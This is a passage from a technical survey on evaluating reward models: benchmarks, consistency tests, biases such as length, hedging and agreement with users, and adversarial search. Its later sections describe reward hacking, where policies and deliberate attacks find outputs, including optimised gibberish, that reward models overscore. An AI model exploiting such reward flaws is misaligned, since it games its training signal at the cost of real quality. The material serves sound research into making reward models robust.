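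The best reward model in the paper scored 97% on chat but 77% on hard chat. Starling-RM-7B was among the top five when the leaderboard opened, yet it ranked the correct answer higher in only 24% of one group of hard pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so something in the wrong answers must have systematically raised their scores.

It is less certain that every pair has a clearly better response. Zhou and colleagues had three people judge a sample of RewardBench pairs, and the judges agreed with the benchmark's labels about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 89% on harmlessness. Some labels may be debatable, or the judges may have missed subtle errors that the labels correctly reflect.

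Frick and colleagues object that deliberately altered responses contain unnatural errors, unlike those found in reward model training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses ordinary responses instead. One part contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes from 6,120 people, who compared 20 language models in more than 121 languages. The other part contains 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from the same language model, which a program or answer key marks as right or wrong. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, so a reward model has to distinguish good answers from bad ones from the same model.

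RMB covers a wider range of situations, with 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues collected responses from 14 language models to 3,197 prompts from real users. GPT-4 listed the features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then rated the responses on a five-point scale. From these ratings they built over 18,000 pairs, as well as lists in which the reward model must score one good response above every worse one. The lists are harder because one mistake fails the whole list. GPT-4o came first overall, but GPT-4 supplied the labels, so its lead may partly reflect similarities between the two models' preferences. People who checked a sample of pairs agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs.

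*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the first RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real users and had not appeared in other tests. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick one correct response from four, so random guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The best one in the paper averaged 84% across all categories but only 66% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

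The sixth category, Ties, has 102 questions that each have several equally good answers. For example, a language model asked to name a colour of the rainbow could say "red" or "green". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above the other colours would train a policy to stop naming them.

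### How well accuracy predicts results

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether benchmark scores predict human approval. They took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, all generated by Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a randomly chosen one and trained Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. They then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes in comparisons that also included three models without this training.

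The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for Llama before the extra training. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly lower than the original Llama, although the differences were within the margin of error. The two highest-rated policies came from the Athene reward models, which four of the benchmark's researchers had helped build.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77 for a reward model's average across categories and 0.80 for its weakest categories. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the rating of the policy it trained. Among these reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to go with worse policies.

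With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 by the standard formula. The comparison also favored PPE, because PPE's votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena.

The negative result for RewardBench is not a reason to prefer reward models that do badly on it, because all nine models were among the better ones, and differences between strong reward models are hard to measure. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models with a wider spread of quality, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the models' scores on the first RewardBench and their accuracy on PPE's human votes. The team also suspects that developers may have tuned public reward models to do well on RewardBench, because scores on the benchmark's two versions agree less for other developers' models than for those the team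 trained.

Accuracy predicts best-of-N results much better. Malik and colleagues used the open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven existing tests, and let 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those tests. The two tasks are similar because in both, the reward model picks the best of several responses. Zhou and colleagues also found positive correlations between RMB and best-of-5 results, and RMB's lists generally predicted those results better than its pairs did. The first RewardBench predicted them poorly.

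Malik and colleagues used each of their 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 gave poor results, so the benchmark was useful for ruling them out. But above a score of about 50, a higher score made little difference among suitable reward models. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to roughly 60, about as high as direct preference optimisation had.

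Some reward models with even higher scores did much worse. Malik and colleagues had built these on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu family. Both families descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough to hurt the results. The effect persisted when the researchers weakened the penalty for drift. Results also fell, though less sharply, when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

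In this case, choosing by benchmark score would have led developers to the wrong reward model, because the best 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama Instruct scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2, while the best one built on the Tulu policy's own starting point scored 68.2. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model. They found the same weakness in other benchmarks. The result fits the proof by Razin and colleagues that the best reward model for training can differ from one policy to another. But the experiment covers one policy and one main algorithm, so it does not show how large the effect is for others.

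### The 2023 claim after the new benchmarks

The four main benchmarks only partly cover the three properties that, according to Lambert and Calandra, researchers typically neglected:

| Benchmark | Main measure | Consistency | Attack success | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Accuracy on pairs | Some tests of sensitivity, such as code with small bugs | No | No |
| PPE | Accuracy on pairs; best-of-32 results | No | No, though best-of-32 can reveal reward hacking | Only for rankings of language models |
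| RMB | Accuracy on pairs and lists | No | No | No |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on sets of four | Partly, through Ties | No | Score gaps in Ties, but not probabilities |

None of these benchmarks searches for inputs that make a particular reward model fail. The misleading answers in RewardBench are the same for every reward model, and the harmful requests in RMB are attacks on a chatbot rather than on a reward model. PPE comes closest with its best-of-N curves, which show whether the chosen answers get worse as the number of candidates grows. The answers did get worse on coding problems with many of the reward models. But 32 ordinary samples are unlikely to include the rare responses that a deliberate search or a long training run might find.

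Gehrmann criticises RewardBench 2 and similar benchmarks for leaving out score calibration, and suspects that this contributes to the weak link between benchmark scores and the performance of trained policies. The criticism is fair, but there are two partial exceptions. Ties checks the relative size of score gaps. PPE reports a Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, but only for predictions of which language model is better overall, not which of two responses people prefer.

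The 2023 claim was partly out of date by October 2025, when Gehrmann's paper appeared, because researchers were by then testing reward models widely and specialised benchmarks such as RM-Bench and reWordBench covered parts of consistency. It was still true of the general benchmarks, which developers are most likely to consult when choosing a reward model.

There is a reasonable case for keeping accuracy as the main metric. Malik and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and their results with low-scoring reward models support the claim that it is necessary. Accuracy can also be measured against objective facts, such as whether code runs, so researchers don't have to decide whose taste should count. In PPE it outperformed more elaborate statistics, and for best-of-N it may be nearly all that a developer needs.

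Researchers who report accuracy can also report calibration. The RewardBench team publishes the score for every response, so anyone can calculate the implied probabilities. RewardBench's pairs are a poor test of calibration, though, because each is supposed to have a clearly better response, so a good reward model should be almost certain every time. PPE's votes are more suitable because they record real disagreement, and there are 16,038 of them, so researchers could test calibration without collecting new labels.

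## Consistency: ignoring changes that do not matter and noticing those that do

Adding a stray space to an answer should barely change the score a reward model gives it, but changing a dose in the answer from 5 mg to 50 mg should lower it a lot. Researchers call both requirements "consistency", although they are nearly opposite and need separate tests.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Invariance is stability under changes that should not matter. Let $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ be edited versions of a prompt and a response. If the edit leaves the response as good as it was, an invariant reward model satisfies

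$$r(\tilde x, \tilde y) \approx r(x, y)$$

Sensitivity is the right reaction to changes that should matter. If $y'$ is a copy of $y$ into which someone has put an error, a sensitive reward model satisfies

$$r(x, y) > r(x, y')$$

A reward model can easily pass a test of one property for the wrong reason. A model that gives every answer the same score is perfectly invariant, even to errors. A model that had memorised the original answers and marked down any change to them would penalise every error, but also every paraphrase.

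*Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, a 2026 study of language-model judges that grade Korean support dialogues, makes the same distinction. Some tests change the meaning of a grading criterion to check whether the verdict changes accordingly, while others preserve the meaning to check whether the verdict stays the same. In earlier work it cites, the judge often kept its verdict after researchers reversed the meaning of rubric criteria.

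The use of "consistency" for both properties has caused confusion. The Contrast Instructions benchmark tests sensitivity, since it changes the meaning and checks whether the scores change too, but Lambert and colleagues (2023) described it as a test of invariance. Shen, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023), acknowledge that they use "consistency" differently from earlier language research, where it meant invariance.

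*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) calls invariance "robustness" and classifies Contrast Instructions under sensitivity. Its own test applies the same edits to every reward model, so it doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

### Similar questions with different answers

Each item in Contrast Instructions has two prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and the other asks what ROM stands for. Shen and colleagues built the items automatically from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were, and kept pairs that were similar but not so similar that they meant the same thing.

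Call the prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their correct answers $y_A$ and $y_B$. Response consistency is the share of items in which the reward model matches the right answer to a given prompt:

$$r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B)$$

Instruction consistency keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt:

$$r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)$$

The team trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on preference pairs from the same datasets. These models averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50%. Majority votes by three team members on 100 items scored 82.8% and 81.7%, respectively.

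A reward model that ignored the prompt would score about 50% on response consistency, because each answer is a good answer to one of the two prompts. A score of 53.6% therefore suggests that these reward models largely ignored the prompt when judging answers. Ordinary preference pairs may do little to teach them to use it, because both responses in a pair usually address the same prompt and a reward model can often pick the better one by its general quality.

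The 49.4% is weaker evidence of a fault, because instruction consistency compares scores across prompts, and Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined a constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Suppose a reward model ranks the answers to every prompt perfectly and scores right answers three points above wrong ones, but its scores for the RAM question are all five points lower than those for the ROM question. It will score "Random Access Memory" higher as an answer to the ROM question and fail the item. Best-of-N would still work perfectly with this model, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

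Shen and colleagues tried two fixes. ConvexDA swaps words in the training responses for synonyms to make five versions of each preference pair, then replaces the original with one of the more distinctive versions. RewardFusion leaves training unchanged and averages each response's score with the scores of nearly identical training examples. Both push similar texts towards similar scores, which can improve invariance, so it's not surprising that they did little to improve results on a test of sensitivity.

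| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With both repairs | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuned on contrast items | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |

Fine-tuning on items in the benchmark's format helped more, though Shen and colleagues call this comparison unfair. Response consistency rose by more than ten points while ordinary accuracy rose by only one, so developers who tracked only accuracy would have seen little of the improvement.

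The team also tested whether the difference affects users. They trained one chatbot with the standard reward model and another with the fine-tuned one, then asked people to compare their answers to questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Shen and colleagues report that raters preferred the second chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The raters found 52% of the second chatbot's answers acceptable, compared with 44% of the first's.

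Usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance stayed at about 92%, even though the fine-tuning had taught matching answers to questions. With only one chatbot for each reward model, some of the difference could be due to chance variation between training runs. Neither chatbot used ConvexDA or RewardFusion, so the experiment gives no evidence that either repair would help users.

### Rewording both responses

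Wu and colleagues tested invariance by editing RewardBench items in 28 ways. Some edits follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and speech-recognition errors. The rest are specific to a subject. For code, the team renamed variables or added the comment "# bad" after each line, and for safety they wrapped harmful requests in known jailbreak prompts.

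They compared rankings instead of raw scores because few edits leave quality exactly unchanged. An answer buried in quotation marks means the same as before, but a reward model could reasonably take off a little for style. If both responses in a pair receive the quotation marks, both should lose about the same amount and the better one should still win. The requirement becomes

$$r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(\tilde x, \tilde y_c) > r(\tilde x, \tilde y_r)$$

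where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Raw scores could also make the shrunken model look invariant, because its scores would barely move under any edit.

The team tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, seven conventional and three generative. All ten lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on the harsher edits. Among the seven conventional models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead on 18 of the 28 edits.

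In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution presents its final answer in a box, and every wrong one presents it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. The models had evidently been using the format as a clue, but they must have been using the mathematics too, or accuracy would have fallen below 50%. RewardBench had therefore overstated how well these models recognise correct solutions.

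Wu and colleagues report the fall in accuracy, which can understate the instability. If an edit turns 10% of pairs from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two points, although 18% of the rankings have changed.

To improve invariance, the team trained a reward model on responses paired with machine-written paraphrases. For a response with a human rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

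$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. The constant $\alpha$, set to 10, controls the strength of that penalty. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy, standard → paraphrase-trained | Accuracy after edits | Drop, in points |
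|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, paraphrase training roughly halves the drop in accuracy, but more than half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original items. On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model is worse both before and after the edits, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

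The method helped with edits quite unlike paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the average drop in accuracy from other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrases hardly changed. The team then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and a language-model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's picks in most comparisons. So the loss of accuracy on the original items may be worth accepting, although the team did not check this with human judges.

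### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests both properties at once by setting style against correctness. In one example, a correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which implies that 50.2% of people would prefer the correct answer. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

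For most items, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger language model's style. GPT-4o produced three versions of each response: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect response is more elaborate.

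| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

If style had no influence, the three numbers in each row would be about equal. Skywork's model had the highest average of the nearly 40 tested, yet it did slightly worse than chance on hard comparisons and got only 28.4% on those in mathematics. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. High accuracy on hard comparisons therefore doesn't show that a model ignores style, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better guide.

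Liu and colleagues have only modest evidence for their claim that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with the performance of trained policies. They compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 across several tasks. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance 7% of the time. The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21.

Newer reward models have some of the same problems, and attempts to solve them have created others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. To test for length bias, they generated an incorrect solution to each school mathematics problem, a correct one of similar length, and a correct one nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally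 often at either length.

The DeBERTa model was no better than chance at the original length but usually preferred the long correct solution. Several newer models were less likely to prefer the correct solution when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Some of this penalty may have been justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions and may have added confusing material, but a reward model should still prefer a long correct solution to a short wrong one.

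For hedging, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the answers in this order:

$$\text{correct} \;\ge\; \text{correct, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{incorrect, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{incorrect}$$

All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

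The order of the options in a question also affected the scores, with deviations of 2 to 28% across positions. The team could not use controlled pairs to test writing style, so they measured how typical each response was of a particular language model, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. These correlations don't show that style itself caused the higher scores, because some language models may simply write better answers.

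Fein and colleagues also added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model already answered correctly. The models agreed with 24 to 63% of wrong suggestions. DeBERTa had the highest rate, 63%, but agreed with only 60% of right suggestions. Since it had answered all these questions correctly without help, any suggestion, right or wrong, seems to have made it less accurate. A reward model from Ai2 agreed with 58% of wrong suggestions and 99.6% of right ones, which looks much more like deference to the user.

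The team reduced some biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal states over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed that direction before the score head computed the score. This reduced the length bias and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections worked for hedging and, in most of the models, for answer order. They did not work for agreement with the user, because they also reduced agreement when the user was right.

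### Circular preferences

A judge that prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent in another way. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot do this, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. Researchers therefore look for such cycles in judges that compare two responses at a time, as many generative reward models do.

*TrustJudge* (2025) defines a non-transitivity ratio, the share of groups of responses in which the judge's verdicts conflict. In groups of three, a judge that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle only 25% of the time, so a ratio of 10% is less reassuring than it sounds. The paper also counts it as a conflict if a judge calls A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but prefers A to C. That seems too strict, because a judge may be unable to detect either of two small differences but still detect their sum.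 The paper also compares the judge's individual scores with its direct comparisons, and counts an inconsistency if the response with the higher score loses the direct comparison.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found non-transitive preferences in GPT-4-Turbo and more of them in the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, probably because a judge that can't detect a difference in quality falls back on biases, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. Better instructions may not help much. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. These judges are several generations old, so these rates of non-transitivity probably don't apply to current ones.

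A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent, so cycles are not always mistakes. Suppose three labellers rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this example, known as Condorcet's paradox, to show that no reward model can represent some group preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels would give all three responses the same score and imply an even split on every pair, when the real split is two to one.

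Some researchers have therefore built general preference models, which take two responses and return a single number comparing them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one family in which swapping the responses flips the number's sign, so their order can't affect which one is preferred, but preferences can still form cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of this kind to train a policy.

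The extra freedom is a disadvantage when the true preferences contain no cycles, a case that *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) works through. A conventional reward model can combine evidence from every comparison that involves a response, while an unrestricted model has to learn each pair separately. The unrestricted model therefore needs more labels to reach the same accuracy, and its errors give a policy more to exploit. Whether it is still worth using depends on how often labellers' preferences really form cycles, rather than only appearing to because of noise.

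### The same item in another language

Translation is a demanding test of invariance because it changes every word but is supposed to preserve the meaning. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and removed items that had serious translation errors or depended on English. They then checked how often a reward model picked the same response in English and in translation.

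They reported this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 80% of the time in each language. Its choices would agree 68% of the time even if its mistakes in the two languages were independent. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is only 0.69.

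No reward model's verdicts in other languages completely matched its English ones. Most disagreements came from general chat rather than reasoning or safety, where answers are easier to verify. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B across the 23 languages (76.6% against 71.8%), but Llama's verdicts changed less from one language to another. *CroCo* (2026) reports that some newer models are more accurate than the benchmark's original ones, but that alone does not show that they are more consistent across languages.

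Recent language-model judges still change their verdicts when the language of an item changes. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) compared four judges on English items, Chinese translations and mixed-language versions, and found that 10.7 to 14.4% of preferences flipped. All four were most accurate in English. But when they did not declare a tie, they chose Chinese more often than English, so they weren't simply favouring English text.

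Inconsistency between languages is usually worse for those with less training data. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), a judge called Jev gave the same verdict in Yoruba as in English for 77.5% of candidate answers. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) trained a judge to reconsider its reasoning when its verdicts differed between languages. On one test, this raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.39, measured by a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. The researchers also checked accuracy, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would be perfectly consistent.

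The language of a response should sometimes affect its score. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares scores for equivalent responses to the same prompt in different languages and treats large differences as inconsistency. But someone who asks a question in Chinese usually wants an answer in Chinese, and may not be able to use an English answer with the same content. The study also finds that some reward models favour English responses even when the question is in Chinese, which is more worrying because few users would want that.

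### Which changes should not matter

Every invariance test relies on a judgment that some edit leaves quality unchanged. One can object that this presupposes the answer, because testers would have to know the true reward before and after the edit to know whether it matters. If they knew that, they could compare the reward model's scores with the true ones directly.

Whether a typo matters depends on the text. A misspelt word in a chat reply is a minor flaw, but one wrong character can break a program or multiply a dose by ten. Wu and colleagues sensibly left mathematics and code out of their typo edits. But in ordinary text they changed a character in at least 30% of the words, and a reader would be right to think less of an answer with that many typos.

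Editing both responses is a good reply to the objection because it needs a weaker assumption. Let $c_c$ and $c_r$ be the quality that an edit takes away from the chosen and the rejected response, and let $r^*$ be the true reward. The chosen response should still win as long as

$$c_c - c_r \;<\; r^*(x, y_c) - r^*(x, y_r)$$

The edit may harm both responses, provided it doesn't harm the better one so much more that their order changes. This is reasonable to assume when one response is correct and the other is wrong, but less certain when the two are close in quality. If two answers are worth 2.0 and 1.8, and typos lower the first by 0.5 because it is full of technical terms but lower the second by only 0.1, their values become 1.5 and 1.7, and a reward model should reverse its ranking.

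However, this method has a serious flaw: it misses biases that change both scores equally. Suppose a reward model adds two points to any response with Markdown formatting. If testers format both responses, both gain two points, the ranking stays the same, and the model passes. But a policy in training produces some responses with formatting and some without, so it will quickly learn to format everything. To catch this bias, testers have to format only one of the two responses.

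*DynaCF* (2026) does that by removing surface features such as formatting, verbosity and tone from the chosen response only. If $y_c'$ is the edited version, the change in the reward model's margin is

$$\big|\,[r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)] - [r(x, y_c') - r(x, y_r)]\,\big| = \big|\,r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_c')\,\big|$$

The method also records whether the rejected response now wins. The rejected response's score cancels out of the change in margin, so the change in margin is just the raw change in score, and the original objection applies to it again. Tone is the clearest problem. The score should fall if an edit turns a kind reply to a grieving person into a brusque one, but it probably shouldn't if the edit makes a list of train times brusque. Whether rudeness matters depends on what the developers told their labellers to value, which can't be determined from the text alone.

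*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests only which features a reward model reacts to, without judging whether it should. The method adds a feature to the lower-scored response, removes it from the higher-scored one, and checks whether the scores move as predicted. Developers can then decide whether the feature should count.

When testers need a verdict, they can choose a standard few people would dispute. A longer proof may be better because it fills a gap or worse because it repeats itself, so testers shouldn't require that length never affect the score. But extra length should never make an invalid proof score higher than a valid one. RM-Bench's hard comparisons and the length test by Fein and colleagues both use this kind of standard, so their results are easier to interpret than a raw change in score. The approach needs a known right answer, so it works well for proofs and programs but helps little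 with tone.

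## Adversarial robustness: searching for responses that are scored too highly

Testers choose the edits in a consistency test before seeing how those edits affect the reward model's scores. A policy in training instead tries responses and learns to write more like the ones that score well, so it can find errors in the reward model that nobody thought to test for. Tests of adversarial robustness copy this process by searching for responses that the reward model scores too highly.

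### What counts as a successful attack

An attack succeeds when it produces two responses that the reward model and the gold reward rank in opposite ways. The gold reward is whatever judgment the experiment treats as correct, such as a human verdict, a stronger model's score or an answer key. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count a success if

$$r(x, y_1) > r(x, y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad g(x, y_1) < g(x, y_2)$$

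where $y_1$ is the attacker's response, $y_2$ an ordinary response to the same prompt, and $g$ the gold reward.

Any imperfect reward model makes mistakes of this kind. One with 80% accuracy gets a fifth of ordinary pairs wrong, and a mistake hardly matters when the two responses are almost equally good. Bukharin and colleagues therefore add a strict criterion for experiments in which the gold reward is a number. The reward model must score the attacker's response above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt, and the response's gold score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average. If gold scores follow a bell curve, only the worst 2.5% of ordinary responses score that low.

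Fixed edits rarely find responses that are scored too highly, because there are too many possible texts to try and the failures may look nothing like what testers expect. A search is more efficient because the attacker can use each score to tell whether the last change helped.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference between random testing and deliberate search can be. The team tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts scored 17.48 on average. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.42, and none beat GPT-5's answer, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the reward model can detect gibberish. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the score. A fixed scrambling step turned everything the language model wrote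 into nonsense before it reached the reward model. At the start of training, 1.1% of the scrambled responses beat GPT-5's answer. By the end, all 800 did, with an average score of 43.78. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 26 points implies that only one person in 200 billion would prefer GPT-5's answer to the gibberish.

The search needed only the reward model's scores. A second version of the attack, with a different scrambling step, succeeded 97.6% of the time, but only with long responses. These responses averaged about 7 points when only their first 1,792 tokens were scored, and over 30 points at the full 2,048 tokens. A test limited to 1,500-token responses would have missed the problem.

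Nonsense is easy to recognize as worse than GPT-5's answer, but most attacks produce text that is harder to assess, so their measured success depends on the gold reward. If the gold judge shares the reward model's weakness, a successful attack will look like a failure. If the judge makes random mistakes, some good responses will count as successful attacks. The gold reward has to be reliable on strange responses in particular, which judges have encountered least often.

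### Optimisation as an unintended attack

Ordinary training also searches for high scores, although nobody intends it as an attack. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this search can go before quality falls. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they had a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs and optimised a policy against each one, with either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

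As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, this divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

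where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for drift. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at 32 samples, for example, it would be back where it started at about 60,000. The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

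Larger reward models and more data both led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The penalty for drift worked much like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

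Normally distributed noise in the scores would not explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score would bring half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would keep rising. The measured curves do turn down, so either the noise produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution would, or the reward model makes systematic errors, as the blind-spot model does on E.

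Real quality could start to fall earlier than the curves indicate, because the gold reward was itself a reward model, built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the ones it was used to evaluate. A response that both models scored too highly would count as an improvement.

Later work has found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-N, select among responses without changing the policy.

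Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, the gain in gold reward is at most

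$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, and collecting more data raises it very slowly. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only 37%.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for at least 97% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels had no noise, and about 95% when noise had flipped a third of them. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

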